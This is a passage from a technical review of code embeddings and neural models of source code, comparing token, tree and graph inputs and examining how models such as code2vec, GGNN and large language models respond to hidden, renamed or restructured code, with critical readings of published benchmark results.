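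They compared these vectors with vectors from GloVe, which learns word vectors by counting which words occur near each other. They trained GloVe on Java code as plain text, and also ran existing models that use no pre-trained vectors.

The first task was to write a one-sentence comment for a Java method. BLEU scores each comment from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human-written one. The best model started from random vectors and scored 33.5, while the same model scored 29.3 with code2vec's vectors. But across four ways of preparing the data, code2vec's vectors gave the higher score twice and random vectors did so twice, with gaps of two to four points.

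The second task was to identify which of 250 programming competition contestants wrote a program, given nine programs from each. A network got 39% right when it started from code2vec's vectors, 50% when it started from GloVe's, and 69% when it started from random vectors. A simpler network that used tf-idf instead of token vectors did best, with 77%. These weighted word counts were also a strong baseline for method names.

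The third task was to find code clones, which are pairs of fragments that do the same thing. The existing tool, SourcererCC, counts the tokens two fragments share. Kang and colleagues replaced this count with the similarity between the fragments' average token vectors. They got the following results on a collection of solutions to 104 programming problems, where about 1% of all pairs are clones.

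| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SourcererCC | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| code2vec vectors | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| GloVe vectors | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Random guessing | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The vectors find far more of the clones, but 97% of the pairs they flag are not clones. Averaged token vectors are evidently similar for most programs, whatever problems the programs solve. Kang and colleagues concluded from all three tasks that these embeddings can't readily improve simpler models.

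Ding, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Can pre-trained code embeddings improve model performance?*, contradicted part of that conclusion. They repeated the authorship task with the same kind of network and found that the original had been badly trained. Accuracy on the training data stayed around 50% with 128 programs per training step but rose above 90% with 64. With the smaller number, the network that started from random vectors reached 87.5% on the test programs, 18 points more than Kang and colleagues had reported and ten more than their tf-idf baseline. Changing this one training setting affected accuracy more than most choices of embedding did.

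Ding and colleagues tested seven sets of token vectors on six tasks. The sets included code2vec, GloVe, and vectors from the first layer of CodeBERT and of CuBERT, a larger pre-trained model of the same kind. Using only the first layer leaves out most of what such models compute.

| Task | Measure | No pre-trained vectors | code2vec | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing comments | BLEU | 14.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 (CodeBERT) |
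| Identifying authors | accuracy | 87.5 | 85.4 | 89.1 (CuBERT) |
| Finding clones | F1 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 91.6 (code2vec) |
| Sorting programs by problem | accuracy | 88.5 | 91.2 | 91.2 (code2vec) |
| Predicting where logging is needed | balanced accuracy | 83.6 | 83.1 | 84.1 (CodeBERT) |
| Predicting defects | F1 | 44.5 | 58.7 | 60.6 (CuBERT) |

They correctly report that pre-trained vectors give the best result on all six tasks, but this compares the best of seven attempts with a single one, which inflates the score as it did with the neurons. The gain on authorship is 1.6 points, or about four of the 250 test programs, and the gain on logging is half a point. A poor choice of pre-trained vectors can also lower the score. CuBERT's vectors scored 75.8% on sorting programs by problem, almost 13 points below random ones.

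In the first five tasks, the vectors are only a starting point that the network adjusts during training, so with enough data it can learn what it needs from any start. A small gain or no gain in these tasks is therefore weak evidence about what an embedding contains. In an extreme example from a companion study, *Towards Learning Generalizable Code Embeddings using Task-agnostic Graph Convolutional Networks*, Ding, Li and colleagues compared five sets of vectors on a clone dataset with about six million pairs, and all five got an F1 of 93.4.

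Defect prediction is the only one of the six tasks that resembles the property-classification test. Its model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The input is the average of the token vectors in a file, and the model can't change those vectors. Pre-trained vectors also help most on this task, with code2vec gaining 14 points. The starting score of 44.5 presumably comes from averaging random vectors, which amounts to a scrambled and compressed word count. The pre-trained vectors must therefore group names in a way that helps predict defects.

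Random vectors are a weak baseline. Logistic regression on word counts would be a better one, because it would show whether the embedding adds anything beyond which words a file contains. Ding and colleagues say they ran such a baseline using tf-idf, and another using traditional software metrics, and that some of the embeddings beat both. They don't report the scores, so the size of the gain is unknown.

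## Benchmarks that compare token, tree and graph inputs

A parser computes the syntax tree from the program text, so the tree contains no information that the text lacks, but it can make some of that information easier to find. For example, the tree records where each loop ends, which a network given only tokens has to infer. Researchers have tested whether this helps by giving networks different inputs and comparing their scores on the same tasks.

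In most of these comparisons, the researchers train the whole network on each task instead of freezing the embedding. A high score therefore means that a network can learn the task from that kind of input, but not that the embedding encoded the answer before this training.

*A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares six tree-based models with two that receive plain tokens. *Abstract Syntax Tree for Programming Language Understanding and Representation* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tests the same networks with several different inputs. *Comparison of Syntactic and Semantic Representations of Programs in Neural Embeddings* (Wright, 2019) does the same with control flow graphs. Fein and Fraser compare nine models on Scratch programs.

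| Comparison | Network | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | changes with the input, as does its size | same |
| Sun and colleagues, tokens against trees | same | same |
| Wright | same | same |
| Fein and Fraser, five trained models | changes with the input, as does its size | same |
| Fein and Fraser, language models | different, and far larger | different |

Only the comparisons by Wright and by Sun and colleagues isolate the effect of the input. In the others, a tree-based model may perform better because of its tree input or because of its network architecture.

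### Eight models on shared tasks

Han and colleagues rebuilt all eight models in the same software and tested them on three tasks. The first was to sort 52,000 C programs by which of 104 programming problems they solve. The second was to detect clones among Java methods from public repositories and among C programs from 15 of the 104 problems. The third was to find, among 999 candidates, the Java method that matches an English query. A search counted as a success if the right method was in the top ten.

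| Model | Input and how the network processes it | Parameters (thousands) | Sorting (accuracy) | Java clones (F1) | C clones (F1) | Search (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | tokens, one after another | 656 | 94.3% | 0.872 | 0.857 | 60.3% |
| Transformer | tokens, each compared with all others | 1,924 | 90.7% | 0.940 | 0.410 | 54.0% |
| TBCNN | tree, through a small sliding window | 231 | 94.0% | 0.920 | 0.496 | 0.8% |
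| AutoenCODE | tree, merging nodes in pairs | 66 | 80.8% | 0.256 | 0.274 | 1.3% |
| code2vec | tree paths, each as one item | 404 | 91.3% | 0.870 | 0.668 | 39.5% |
| code2seq | tree paths, node by node | 938 | 84.9% | 0.896 | 0.249 | 72.7% |
| GGNN | tree with added edges for control and data flow | 294 | 96.1% | 0.906 | 0.880 | 44.4% |
| ASTNN | tree cut into statements, in order | 329 | 98.1% | 0.939 | 0.935 | 40.7% |

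Han and colleagues found that no single tree-based model beats the token models on every task. ASTNN comes closest. It makes a third as many sorting errors as the LSTM and ranks first at detecting C clones, but it only ties with the transformer at detecting Java clones and ranks fifth on code search.

They add that for any particular task, some tree-based model does better than the token models. That is nearly true, but on Java clones the transformer has the highest F1 by a small margin. The comparison also favors the tree-based models, because there are six of them and only two token models, which gives them more chances to have the best score.

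On sorting, GGNN and ASTNN rank highest, and the two token models as a group do better than the four models that use only the tree. Han and colleagues infer that control and data flow may indicate what a program does better than syntax does. But ASTNN's "control flow" is only the order in which the statements appear in the text, which an LSTM also follows. ASTNN's lead could come from combining that order with a tree for each statement, or from a network that suits short student programs.

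The search scores of TBCNN and AutoenCODE should not count against trees. Picking ten of the 999 candidates at random would succeed 1.0% of the time, and these two models did no better, so they learned nothing about the search task. A failed training run is a likelier explanation than the one Han and colleagues suggest, which is that building a vector from the leaves to the root misses the features that match a query. TBCNN's input includes the names in the code, and it does well on two of the other tests, so it should have beaten random guessing if its search training had worked at all.

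The low F1 scores on C clones may also be due to the classification threshold. Only 6% of the pairs are clones, and Han and colleagues counted a pair as a clone when the predicted probability exceeded 0.5. At that threshold, the transformer had a precision of 94.5% but a recall of only 26%, and code2seq had a precision of 85% and a recall of 15%. A lower threshold might have raised both models' F1 scores a lot.

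The gap between code2vec and code2seq shows how much the results depend on the network. Both receive paths between leaves of the tree, and Han and colleagues used the same kind of attention in both. Code2seq leads by 33 points on search but trails by more than six points on sorting. The main difference is that only code2seq processes the nodes along each path. Han and colleagues attribute the search result to these inner nodes, but if so, it is odd that they don't help with sorting.

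Size doesn't explain the ranking either. The largest model is the transformer, which is mediocre on sorting, and ASTNN has about a sixth as many parameters. But these counts assume a vocabulary of 1,000. In the clone task, code2vec's vocabulary had 43,343 tokens and 28,763 paths. At 128 parameters each, those entries alone total 9.2 million, compared with 2.7 million for code2seq. So the choice of input changes a model's size even when its layers stay the same.

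### Which tokens the predictions depend on

Han and colleagues then tried to find out which parts of a program each model used. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the model's output for a program with its output for a blank input made of zeros, and divides the difference among the elements of the program. If F is the output and x the input vector, the share of the number xᵢ is

aᵢ = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ dα

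Roughly, you increase the input from zero to its full value and add up how much each number in it changes the output along the way. These contributions sum to F(x) − F(0).

One of their examples is a short C program that reverses the digits of a number. LSTM, TBCNN, GGNN and ASTNN classified it correctly, and in three of the four, the line with the `for` loop contributed much of the prediction. In GGNN and ASTNN, the two statements in the loop that reverse the digits also contributed. In three of the four models that misclassified the program, the loop line contributed almost nothing. AutoenCODE misclassified it even though the reversing statements contributed to its prediction.

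In the search example, the query was "count number of chars that match in two strings starting from front". The four models that ranked the right method in the top ten all credited words such as "match", "length" and "char". The other four missed "length".

So the successful models seem to rely on much the same tokens, whatever form their input takes. This would explain why plain text is so competitive. It contains the important words directly, whereas some tree-based models place keywords and method calls in the inner nodes and then lose them. Han and colleagues recommend that designers of tree-based models make full use of those nodes.

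The evidence for this is thin, especially for the token models. Han and colleagues looked at three programs per task, then averaged the credit by type of tree node over many programs. The averages leave out LSTM and the transformer because their inputs have no tree nodes. The method also needs a neutral blank input. For clone detection, a blank program should get a probability near zero, but LSTM gave it 0.25 on average, so in some cases its credits start from a prediction that already leans towards "clone".

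In the clone example, one method copies the lines of several files into a new file, and the other is a test helper that copies a stream into memory and checks whether it contains a given string. The benchmark counts them as clones because both read from an input and write to an output. Seven of the eight models also classified them as clones, and the key tokens were the names of the input and output streams. A model can evidently do well on such pairs just by detecting which library classes they use.

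### The same network with different inputs

In a cleaner test, Sun and colleagues trained a transformer and a BiLSTM (an LSTM that processes the input in both directions) on four versions of the same Java methods. The first was the plain tokens. The second was the syntax tree written as text, with brackets around each node. The third was the same text with every leaf hidden, so that it showed the structure without the names and values. The fourth combined the vector for the tokens with the vector for the bare structure.

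The tasks were detecting clones, writing comments and searching for methods. For search, the table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/rank for the right method. MRR is 1 if the right method always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Network | Input | Clones (F1) | Comments (BLEU) | Search (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | tokens | 89.6 | 10.1 | 0.301 |
| BiLSTM | tree | 75.8 | 9.0 | 0.197 |
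| BiLSTM | tree, leaves hidden | 41.8 | 7.0 | 0.014 |
| BiLSTM | tokens plus tree with leaves hidden | 88.0 | 9.8 | 0.313 |
| Transformer | tokens | 93.5 | 15.1 | 0.477 |
| Transformer | tree | 91.8 | 15.0 | 0.349 |
| Transformer | tree, leaves hidden | 63.0 | 11.6 | 0.096 |
| Transformer | tokens plus tree with leaves hidden | 92.6 | 14.7 | 0.484 |

(For the transformer with tokens, Sun and colleagues print an F1 of 93.74, but their precision and recall give 93.47, so two digits probably changed places.)

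Tokens beat the tree on all three tasks with both networks. On clone detection, the gap is 14 points with the BiLSTM but less than two with the transformer, so much of the BiLSTM's gap can't come from the tree itself. The length of the written-out tree is a likely cause. The statement `int a=1;` has five tokens, but its tree has eight nodes, each named at both its opening and closing brackets. A BiLSTM has to carry information through this longer sequence step by step, while a transformer can compare distant parts directly.

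Another of their experiments supports this explanation. A TreeLSTM, which combines the vectors of child nodes into their parents instead of treating the tree as text, reached 88.0 on clones with the same trees, 12 points more than the BiLSTM got from the flattened trees and within two points of what the BiLSTM got from tokens. But the TreeLSTM scored only 0.152 on search, so following the tree structure does not solve the problem for every task.

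The tree a model receives also depends on the parser. Sun and colleagues parsed the same methods with four parsers. For the clone task, the average tree had 312 nodes with one parser and 709 with another, and the TreeLSTM's F1 ranged from 80.4 to 88.0. The choice of parser affected the TreeLSTM's F1 more than the choice between tokens and trees affected the transformer's.

The bare structure does help detect clones. The transformer got an F1 of 63 without any names or values, while a classifier that always answers "yes" would get 24, since the published counts imply that about 56,800 of the 415,416 test pairs are clones. But the structure adds little once the tokens are available. Combining the two inputs slightly lowered the scores on clones and comments and raised the search scores by about 0.01, which could easily be the difference between two training runs.

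The exact size of the search gap is uncertain. Sun and colleagues report an MRR of 0.197 for the BiLSTM with trees in this comparison, but 0.283 for what should be the same model in their later experiments. The second figure would put trees almost level with tokens. However, they also break down the 10,955 test queries and give the average score on those where each input did better. Those averages put tokens clearly ahead, by 0.10 for the BiLSTM and 0.17 for the transformer.

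### Clones with little shared text

Sun and colleagues also looked for cases where trees help, following an earlier suggestion that tokens, trees and graphs each give a different view of the same code. For each clone pair, they computed the proportion of distinct tokens that its two methods share. They then counted the clones that the transformer found with only one of the two inputs.

| Shared tokens | Found only with tokens | Found only with the tree |
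|---|---|---|
| up to 15% | 396 | 637 |
| more than 15% | 1,466 | 528 |

The tree input has an advantage when two methods share few words, as one would hope from an input that shows structure. The advantage is small, a difference of 241 clones, or 0.4% of all the clones in the test.

For the other two tasks, Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that trees do better when the code contains few of the words in the comment or query. Their counts support only a weaker claim. Among the search queries with the least overlap, the transformer ranked the right method higher with tokens in 1,417 cases and with the tree in 750. The tree's share of the wins was 35% for these queries and 25% for those with the most overlap, so the gap was narrower when overlap was low, but tokens still won more often. For comments with the least overlap, the two inputs were about even, with 1,257 wins for tokens and 1,239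 for the tree.

All such counts are hard to interpret because they lack a control. Over the whole test set, the tree led to a better comment than tokens in 4,476 cases and to a worse one in 4,965. Two transformers trained on the same tokens from different random starting weights would also produce many different comments, and each would produce the better one in some cases. Without knowing how many, one can't say how much of the 4,476 is due to the tree. The clone result is more convincing because the better input changes with the amount of shared text, which chance alone wouldn't produce.

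### Control flow graphs and a network that blurs them

Wright expected control flow to help more than tokens or trees, since it is closer to what a program does. To test this, Wright trained three autoencoders that differed only in the graph connecting the tokens. They were trained on 13,000 Java methods in which most names had been replaced with a generic `id` token, which left 143 different tokens.

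| Graph | Tokens reproduced correctly |
|---|---|
| control flow | 83.0% |
| each token linked to the next | 83.5% |
| no links at all | 98.5% |

This is the reverse of the order that Wright had predicted, and the reason lies in the network. Each layer of a graph convolution computes

H′ = A H W

where H holds one vector per token, A records which tokens are connected, and W holds the learned weights. Multiplying by A adds up the vectors of a token and its neighbours, and all of them share the same weights. For a token with one neighbour, the result is the same whether the token is `(` and the neighbour `id` or the other way round. After four layers, the network has mixed several tokens together and can't tell which one belongs at which position.

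Without links, the token encodings aren't mixed, so each token has four numbers to itself, enough to distinguish most of 143 possibilities. Wright points out that this network encodes each token separately and contains no information about the program as a whole. Its 98.5% result therefore doesn't support using simpler input.

The fair comparison is between the first two rows, where control flow made no clear difference. Most of the methods have almost no branches, so their two graphs were nearly identical. Wright's result is mainly evidence against plain graph convolutions. The GGNN in the comparison by Han and colleagues also works on a graph, but it keeps a separate state for each node and updates it with learned gates. It came second on sorting and on C clones.

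### Scratch programs

Fein and Fraser published the most recent of these comparisons in July 2026. The main task was to predict the name of a sprite, an animated figure in a Scratch program, from the sprite's scripts. They trained five models on 1.8 million sprites and tested them on 169,187 others. They also asked four language models, without further training, to suggest ten names for each sprite.

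| Model | Input | F1 | Right name among ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGNN | tree with control- and data-flow edges | 0.550 | 58% |
| ASTNN | tree cut into statements | 0.342 | 48% |
| code2vec | tree paths, each as one item | 0.282 | 52% |
| code2seq | tree paths, node by node | 0.259 | 52% |
| NeuralCodeSum (a transformer) | tokens | 0.159 | 26% |
| Gemma 3 | text | 0.081 | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini | text | 0.076 | 9% |
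| Mistral Small 3.1 | text | 0.015 | 2% |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 | text | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Here, unlike in the Java and C benchmarks, models whose input includes more structure rank higher. Fein and Fraser think this is because Scratch programs contain so few names. Java methods are full of names chosen by the programmer, which often hint at what the method does, while Scratch scripts consist mostly of standard blocks such as "move 10 steps", and programmers rarely define their own variables or procedures. A model therefore has to use the way the blocks fit together.

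Scratch programs also spread their logic over several scripts that run at the same time and trigger each other by sending messages. In the syntax tree, these scripts connect only at the top, so most of code2vec's paths, which could be at most eight steps long, stay within one script. In a token sequence, the scripts appear in the order the programmer added them. The GGNN's graph has an edge from each block that sends a message to the block that receives it, as well as edges between successive uses of a variable.

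This is a plausible account of why the graph led, but Fein and Fraser didn't test it by training a GGNN without the extra edges. The lead could also come from other parts of the model. GGNN builds a name word by word and can produce names it never saw in training, whereas code2vec and ASTNN choose from a fixed list. Code2seq also builds names word by word and does much worse, so word-by-word naming can't be the whole explanation. The size of the lead also depends on the measure. GGNN leads code2vec by 27 points on F1, which gives every name equal weight however rare it is, but by six points on the share of sprites with the right name among ten guesses.

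The language models' low scores are weak evidence about how well text works as an input. The models were not trained on the task, and none of the four was the strongest of its time. Many sprite names are also hard to guess exactly, and a sensible suggestion such as "ship" for a sprite called "boat" gets no credit.

Fein and Fraser repeated the test on sprites whose names use only the basic Latin alphabet, and the order of the trained models stayed the same, with GGNN at 0.584. They then tested 5,000 sprites in each of ten languages. GGNN had the highest F1 in eight languages, including English (0.370). ASTNN narrowly beat it in Japanese, and code2seq came first in Chinese, with 0.207 against GGNN's 0.155. GPT-5-mini overtook code2vec in six languages. The advantage of training on Scratch thus depends on how much of the training data was in the programmer's language.

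Fein and Fraser compared only GGNN and the language model Qwen 3 Embedding on the remaining tasks. Two of these tasks resemble the property-classification test because one version of each model stays frozen.

In the first, the classifier had to assign projects to categories such as games, animations and stories. Qwen's vectors gave an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.35 for the frozen GGNN and 0.48 for a GGNN that Fein and Fraser trained further on the task. They suggest that block types are enough to identify many categories. For example, games react to keys and mouse clicks, and animations mostly change how sprites look. A plain list of blocks shows this just as well as a graph.

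The second task was to recognise which of 24 starter projects a user had modified. The frozen GGNN scored 0.91 and Qwen 0.89, and all versions of both models had at least 97% accuracy. The modified projects share most of their code with the originals, so the task is easy for any reasonable embedding.

Fein and Fraser also checked whether vectors reflect how well a program works. For each of three exercises, they took 41 attempts by pupils and measured the distance between each attempt's vector and that of a correct solution. In the first exercise, this distance accounted for 45% of the variation in the share of tests passed with GGNN, and 37% with Qwen given the whole program at once. The GGNN figure may be inflated, because the exercise builds on a public project and GGNN had probably trained on similar ones. In the second exercise, which allows several different solutions, the distance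 accounted for only 13% with GGNN. In the third, it accounted for 44% with Qwen given whole programs and 49% with Qwen given one sprite at a time.

Finally, Fein and Fraser followed 48 pupils through a lesson and saved their programs every minute. They again gave the models the whole program as input. The position of a program's vector between those of the starting project and the solution accounted for 74% of the variation in tests passed when the vectors came from GGNN, and 71% when they came from Qwen. These figures are high for models that had no training on the exercise. But pupils who add features also add blocks, and the study reports no baseline that only counts blocks.

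## Experiments that hide or change part of the program

In ordinary code, names, structure and length vary together. A method that searches an array usually contains a loop and an `if`, has a parameter called something like `target`, and is longer than three lines. If a classifier recognises such methods from their vectors, its accuracy doesn't show which of these features it used. An experimenter can find out by changing one feature, keeping the others fixed and recomputing the vector. If the same code always produces the same prediction, any change in the prediction comes from the edit.

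One could test whether Saletta and Ferretti's best complexity neuron responds to length by adding ten unused declarations to a method. This makes the method longer but leaves its cyclomatic complexity the same, so if the neuron's activation rose, it would be responding at least partly to length. They didn't run such a test. Most experiments that hide or change part of the program have dealt with names instead.

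### Hiding names or paths from code2vec

Alon and colleagues trained code2vec as usual, then replaced parts of every path-context with an "unknown" symbol and measured how well the model still predicted method names.

| What the model receives | F1 |
|---|---|
| both leaf values and the path | 58.4 |
| both leaf values | 40.6 |
| one leaf value and the path | 30.7 |
| the path | 12.3 |
| one leaf value | 10.7 |

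(The published precision and recall for the last row give 10.5.)

The second leaf value adds 28 points when the path is visible and 30 when it isn't. The path adds 18 points when both leaf values are visible and 20 when only one is. The leaves therefore matter more than the path, which is nearly useless to this model on its own. Alon and colleagues point out that the full score is higher than the sum of the scores for the leaves alone and the path alone, which means the model learned to use them in combination.

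Structure may still reveal a good deal about a method's name, because the model was trained with both paths and leaves and never had to learn to predict names from paths alone. The leaves also include more than names chosen by the programmer. Of the 17 leaves in `indexOf`, ten are the variables `a`, `x` and `i`. The other seven are types, numbers and the built-in field `length`, which no programmer could rename.

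### Training without variable names

Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec*, avoided both problems by hiding only variable names and hiding them during training too. They had noticed that a variable name could easily mislead the standard model. It correctly named a recursive factorial method whose parameter was `n`, giving `factorial` a probability of 48%. When they renamed the parameter `total`, it predicted `getTotal` with a probability of 84%. The vectors for the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.64, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. In another method, misspelling `done` as `don` produced a vector whose similarity to the original was only 0.24. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such changes occur.

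For the main experiment, they replaced each variable name in the training code with random letters and retrained code2vec. Their tool couldn't process some of the files, so they also trained a model with normal names on an equally small dataset. The table gives both models' F1 scores for predicting method names.

| Variable names in training | Test code with normal names | Test code with random names |
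|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.431 | 0.343 |
| random | 0.384 | 0.386 |

Hiding the names only at test time lowers the score by 0.088, but a model trained and tested without them scores only 0.045 lower. About half of the first drop therefore came from removing the names after the model had learned to depend on them. Alon and colleagues' experiment probably exaggerated the importance of the leaves in the same way.

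The first loss is also only a fifth of the score, whereas hiding every leaf value lowered code2vec's score by nearly four fifths. The data differ, but this suggests that code2vec gets much of its information from types, literals and the names of called methods.

Compton and colleagues then tested the vectors on tasks that code2vec had not been trained for. Each task was to classify whole Java classes or pairs of code fragments. They computed a vector for every method in a file, combined these number by number (for instance, by taking the average or the minimum) and trained a linear support vector machine on the result. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the accuracy expected by chance:

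κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Task | κ, normal names in training | κ, random names in training |
|---|---|---|
| Image-processing or web code | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Type of algorithm (seven classes) | 0.699 | 0.758 |
| Duplicate files | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Duplicate functions | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Code with or without a known bug | 0.265 | 0.285 |
| Type of malware | 0.448 | 0.449 |
| Author | 0.261 | 0.200 |

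The largest gain is in classifying types of algorithm, and the largest loss is in identifying authorship. We would expect this if training without names makes the vectors reflect naming habits less and what the code does more. Compton and colleagues included authorship because a good embedding of functionality should perform badly on it.

The gains are small, however. The algorithm dataset has only 182 files, so the improvement amounts to about nine of them. On image-processing and web code, it is about six files out of 305 if the two classes are equally common. Compton and colleagues report p-values far below 0.001 for both, but they got these by splitting the same files into training and test sets over and over, which can't show how the result would vary with other files. They also trained each version of code2vec only once. It is safer to conclude that code2vec loses little on most of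 these tasks without variable names than that it improves. (Saletta's ast2vec, by contrast, grouped security weaknesses slightly better with identifiers than without.)

### Edits that keep the behaviour the same

A semantics-preserving transformation changes the text of a program but not its behaviour. For example, `indexOf` works just as well with a `while` loop:

```
int indexOf(int[] a, int x) {
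    int i = 0;
    while (i < a.length) {
        if (a[i] == x) return i;
        i++;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

This version also has 47 tokens, which are the same except that `while` replaces `for` and a few have moved. The input to the variant of doc2vec that ignores word order therefore differs by only one word.

To code2vec, it is a much bigger change. Every path that went through the `for` node is now different, including this one from the loop test to the returned value:

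⟨ length, Name ↑ FieldAccess ↑ Comparison ↑ **For** ↓ If ↓ Return ↓ Name, i ⟩

⟨ length, Name ↑ FieldAccess ↑ Comparison ↑ **While** ↓ If ↓ Return ↓ Name, i ⟩

The two paths have separate entries in code2vec's lookup table, no matter how similar they look. The edit does not change paths that stay within one part of the method, such as the one from `x` in the test to the returned `i`.

| Edit to `indexOf` | Tokens | Path-contexts (before limits on length and width) |
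|---|---|---|
| rename `i` to `k` | 5 of 47 change | 70 of 136 change, all in their leaf values |
| `for` to `while` | 1 of 47 changes, several move | 109 of 136 change, all in their paths |

Rabin, Wang and Alipour (2019), in *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, replaced the `for` loop with a `while` loop in a method that checks whether a number is prime. The code2vec model had predicted the name `isPrime` for the original method, but after the edit its top prediction was `skip`, and `isPrime` wasn't among its top five.

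In a much larger later study, *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) trained code2vec, code2seq and the graph network GGNN to predict method names, then made 2.8 million copies of test methods, each with one edit. The table gives the percentage of copies for which the predicted name changed, across three Java datasets combined.

| Edit | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
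|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable (to `var0`, for example) | 45% | 48% | 33% |
| Swap two independent statements | 65% | 43% | 29% |
| Add an unused string variable | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Exchange `for` and `while` | 52% | 44% | 33% |
| Replace `switch` with `if` | 38% | 33% | 45% |
| Reverse a true-or-false variable and its uses | 49% | 49% | 33% |

Most of the changed predictions went from one wrong name to another, so these figures sound worse than they are. When code2vec was trained on the largest dataset, renaming a variable changed 42% of its predictions. Of all predictions, 37% went from one wrong name to another, 3% from right to wrong, and 1% from wrong to right. The model lost 17% of the names it had got right. Rabin and colleagues report that, averaged over all the edits, code2vec lost 23% of its correct names, code2seq 20% and GGNN under 5%. These losses are still large for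 edits that any Java programmer would regard as trivial.

A model's accuracy can hide such instability. An unused variable can be added to almost every method, so the scores before and after this edit are directly comparable. On the largest dataset, the edit changed 31% of code2vec's predictions but lowered its F1 only from 37.7 to 36.3. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports a more extreme example from hardware code. Renaming identifiers raised the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model by 9.8 points, yet the model got wrong 19.5% of the cases it had previously got right.

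Rabin and colleagues conclude that GGNN generalises better because its graph includes data and control dependencies. This is plausible, but GGNN's results for the unused variable are hard to reconcile. The share of exactly correct names stayed at about 23.5%, while F1 fell from 55.2 to 36.1. Both can be true only if the partly correct names got drastically worse while the fully correct ones were unaffected. It seems at least as likely that the researchers processed the original and edited methods differently, so GGNN's apparent stability needs to be confirmed.

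Swapping two statements disturbs code2vec most, which is also odd because the model ignores the order of its path-contexts. If the software always starts a path at the leaf that comes first in the text, the swap reverses the paths between the two statements, and a reversed path has its own entry in the lookup table. The sample also differs because only methods with at least two independent statements qualify. This rules out the shortest methods, and code2vec's predictions change more often in longer ones.

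Code2vec's random sampling of path-contexts could account for some of the changes in the predicted names of longer methods, since the model might give the same unedited method two different names. Rabin and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Running the model twice on the original code would have given a baseline to subtract.

### Uninformative and misleading names in language models

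In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of uninformative and misleading names. They replaced the names defined within a snippet either with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` or with names from an unrelated snippet. The models include chat and embedding models, but all date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows some of the results.

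| Task | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this description fit the code? (accuracy) | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| Find code from a description (MRR) | CodeBERT | 0.931 | 0.728 | 0.371 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 0.940 | 0.798 | 0.458 |
| | text-embedding-3 | 0.915 | 0.722 | 0.472 |
| Complete a function (share that pass the tests) | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
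| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |

The code search results are the most relevant to code embeddings, because the models rank code by how similar its vector is to the description's vector. Replacing names with placeholders lowers the scores by 15% to 22%, and replacing them with misleading names lowers the scores by roughly half or more. GraphCodeBERT, a version of CodeBERT that also receives information on how data flows between variables, loses somewhat less than CodeBERT but still depends heavily on names.

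Shen and colleagues tested whether misleading names lower a chat model's score because the model relies on them or only because strange code confuses it. They gave the models two descriptions, one of the code itself and one of the snippet that had supplied the false names, and asked which was right. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with both the original names and placeholders, but only 76% of the time with misleading names. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 showed the same pattern. The placeholder results show that these three models could choose correctly from the rest of the code, yet in roughly a quarter of cases they went with the misleading names even though the code contradicted them. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 93% with the original names to 81% with placeholders and 52%, almost the rate expected from guessing, with misleading names.

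Shen and colleagues tried to correct this in two ways. They told a chat model that names might be unreliable, showed it examples, or asked it to replace the names before answering. These methods improved several of the scores on misleading names but never closed the gap. For smaller models, they replaced names with placeholders in all or half of the training data. The table shows the effect on summaries written by one of these models, CodeT5. The measure is ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words shared with a human-written summary.

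| Training data for CodeT5 | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| all placeholders | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| half and half | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

Compton and colleagues suggested mixing the two kinds of data for code2vec, so that it could use names without depending on them. For CodeT5, mixing works well when names are missing and does no harm when they are normal, but it gives hardly any protection against false names. This is probably because names in the mixed data are either accurate or absent, so the model is never trained on false ones.

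Renaming affects somewhat newer models to very different degrees. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models to predict the output of short Python functions, then tested them again after renaming everything in the functions with common names from other projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, and the eleven open-weight models lost three points on average, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8%.

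GPT-5.2's result is probably not strong evidence that the model relies on names, because almost any departure from the published test seems to lower its score by about 20 points. It also scored 76% when Spiess and colleagues left the functions unchanged and only added instructions about types and errors to the prompt, and 80% when they changed the inputs. The model may have memorised some of the answers.

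Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found more direct signs of memorised answers, which names seem to help trigger. They changed the inputs to programs from a coding benchmark so that the outputs should also change. With the original names, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old output for nine programs. It did so for five when the names were hard to tell apart, such as long strings of similar characters, and for three when the names were misleading.

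### When a model should use names

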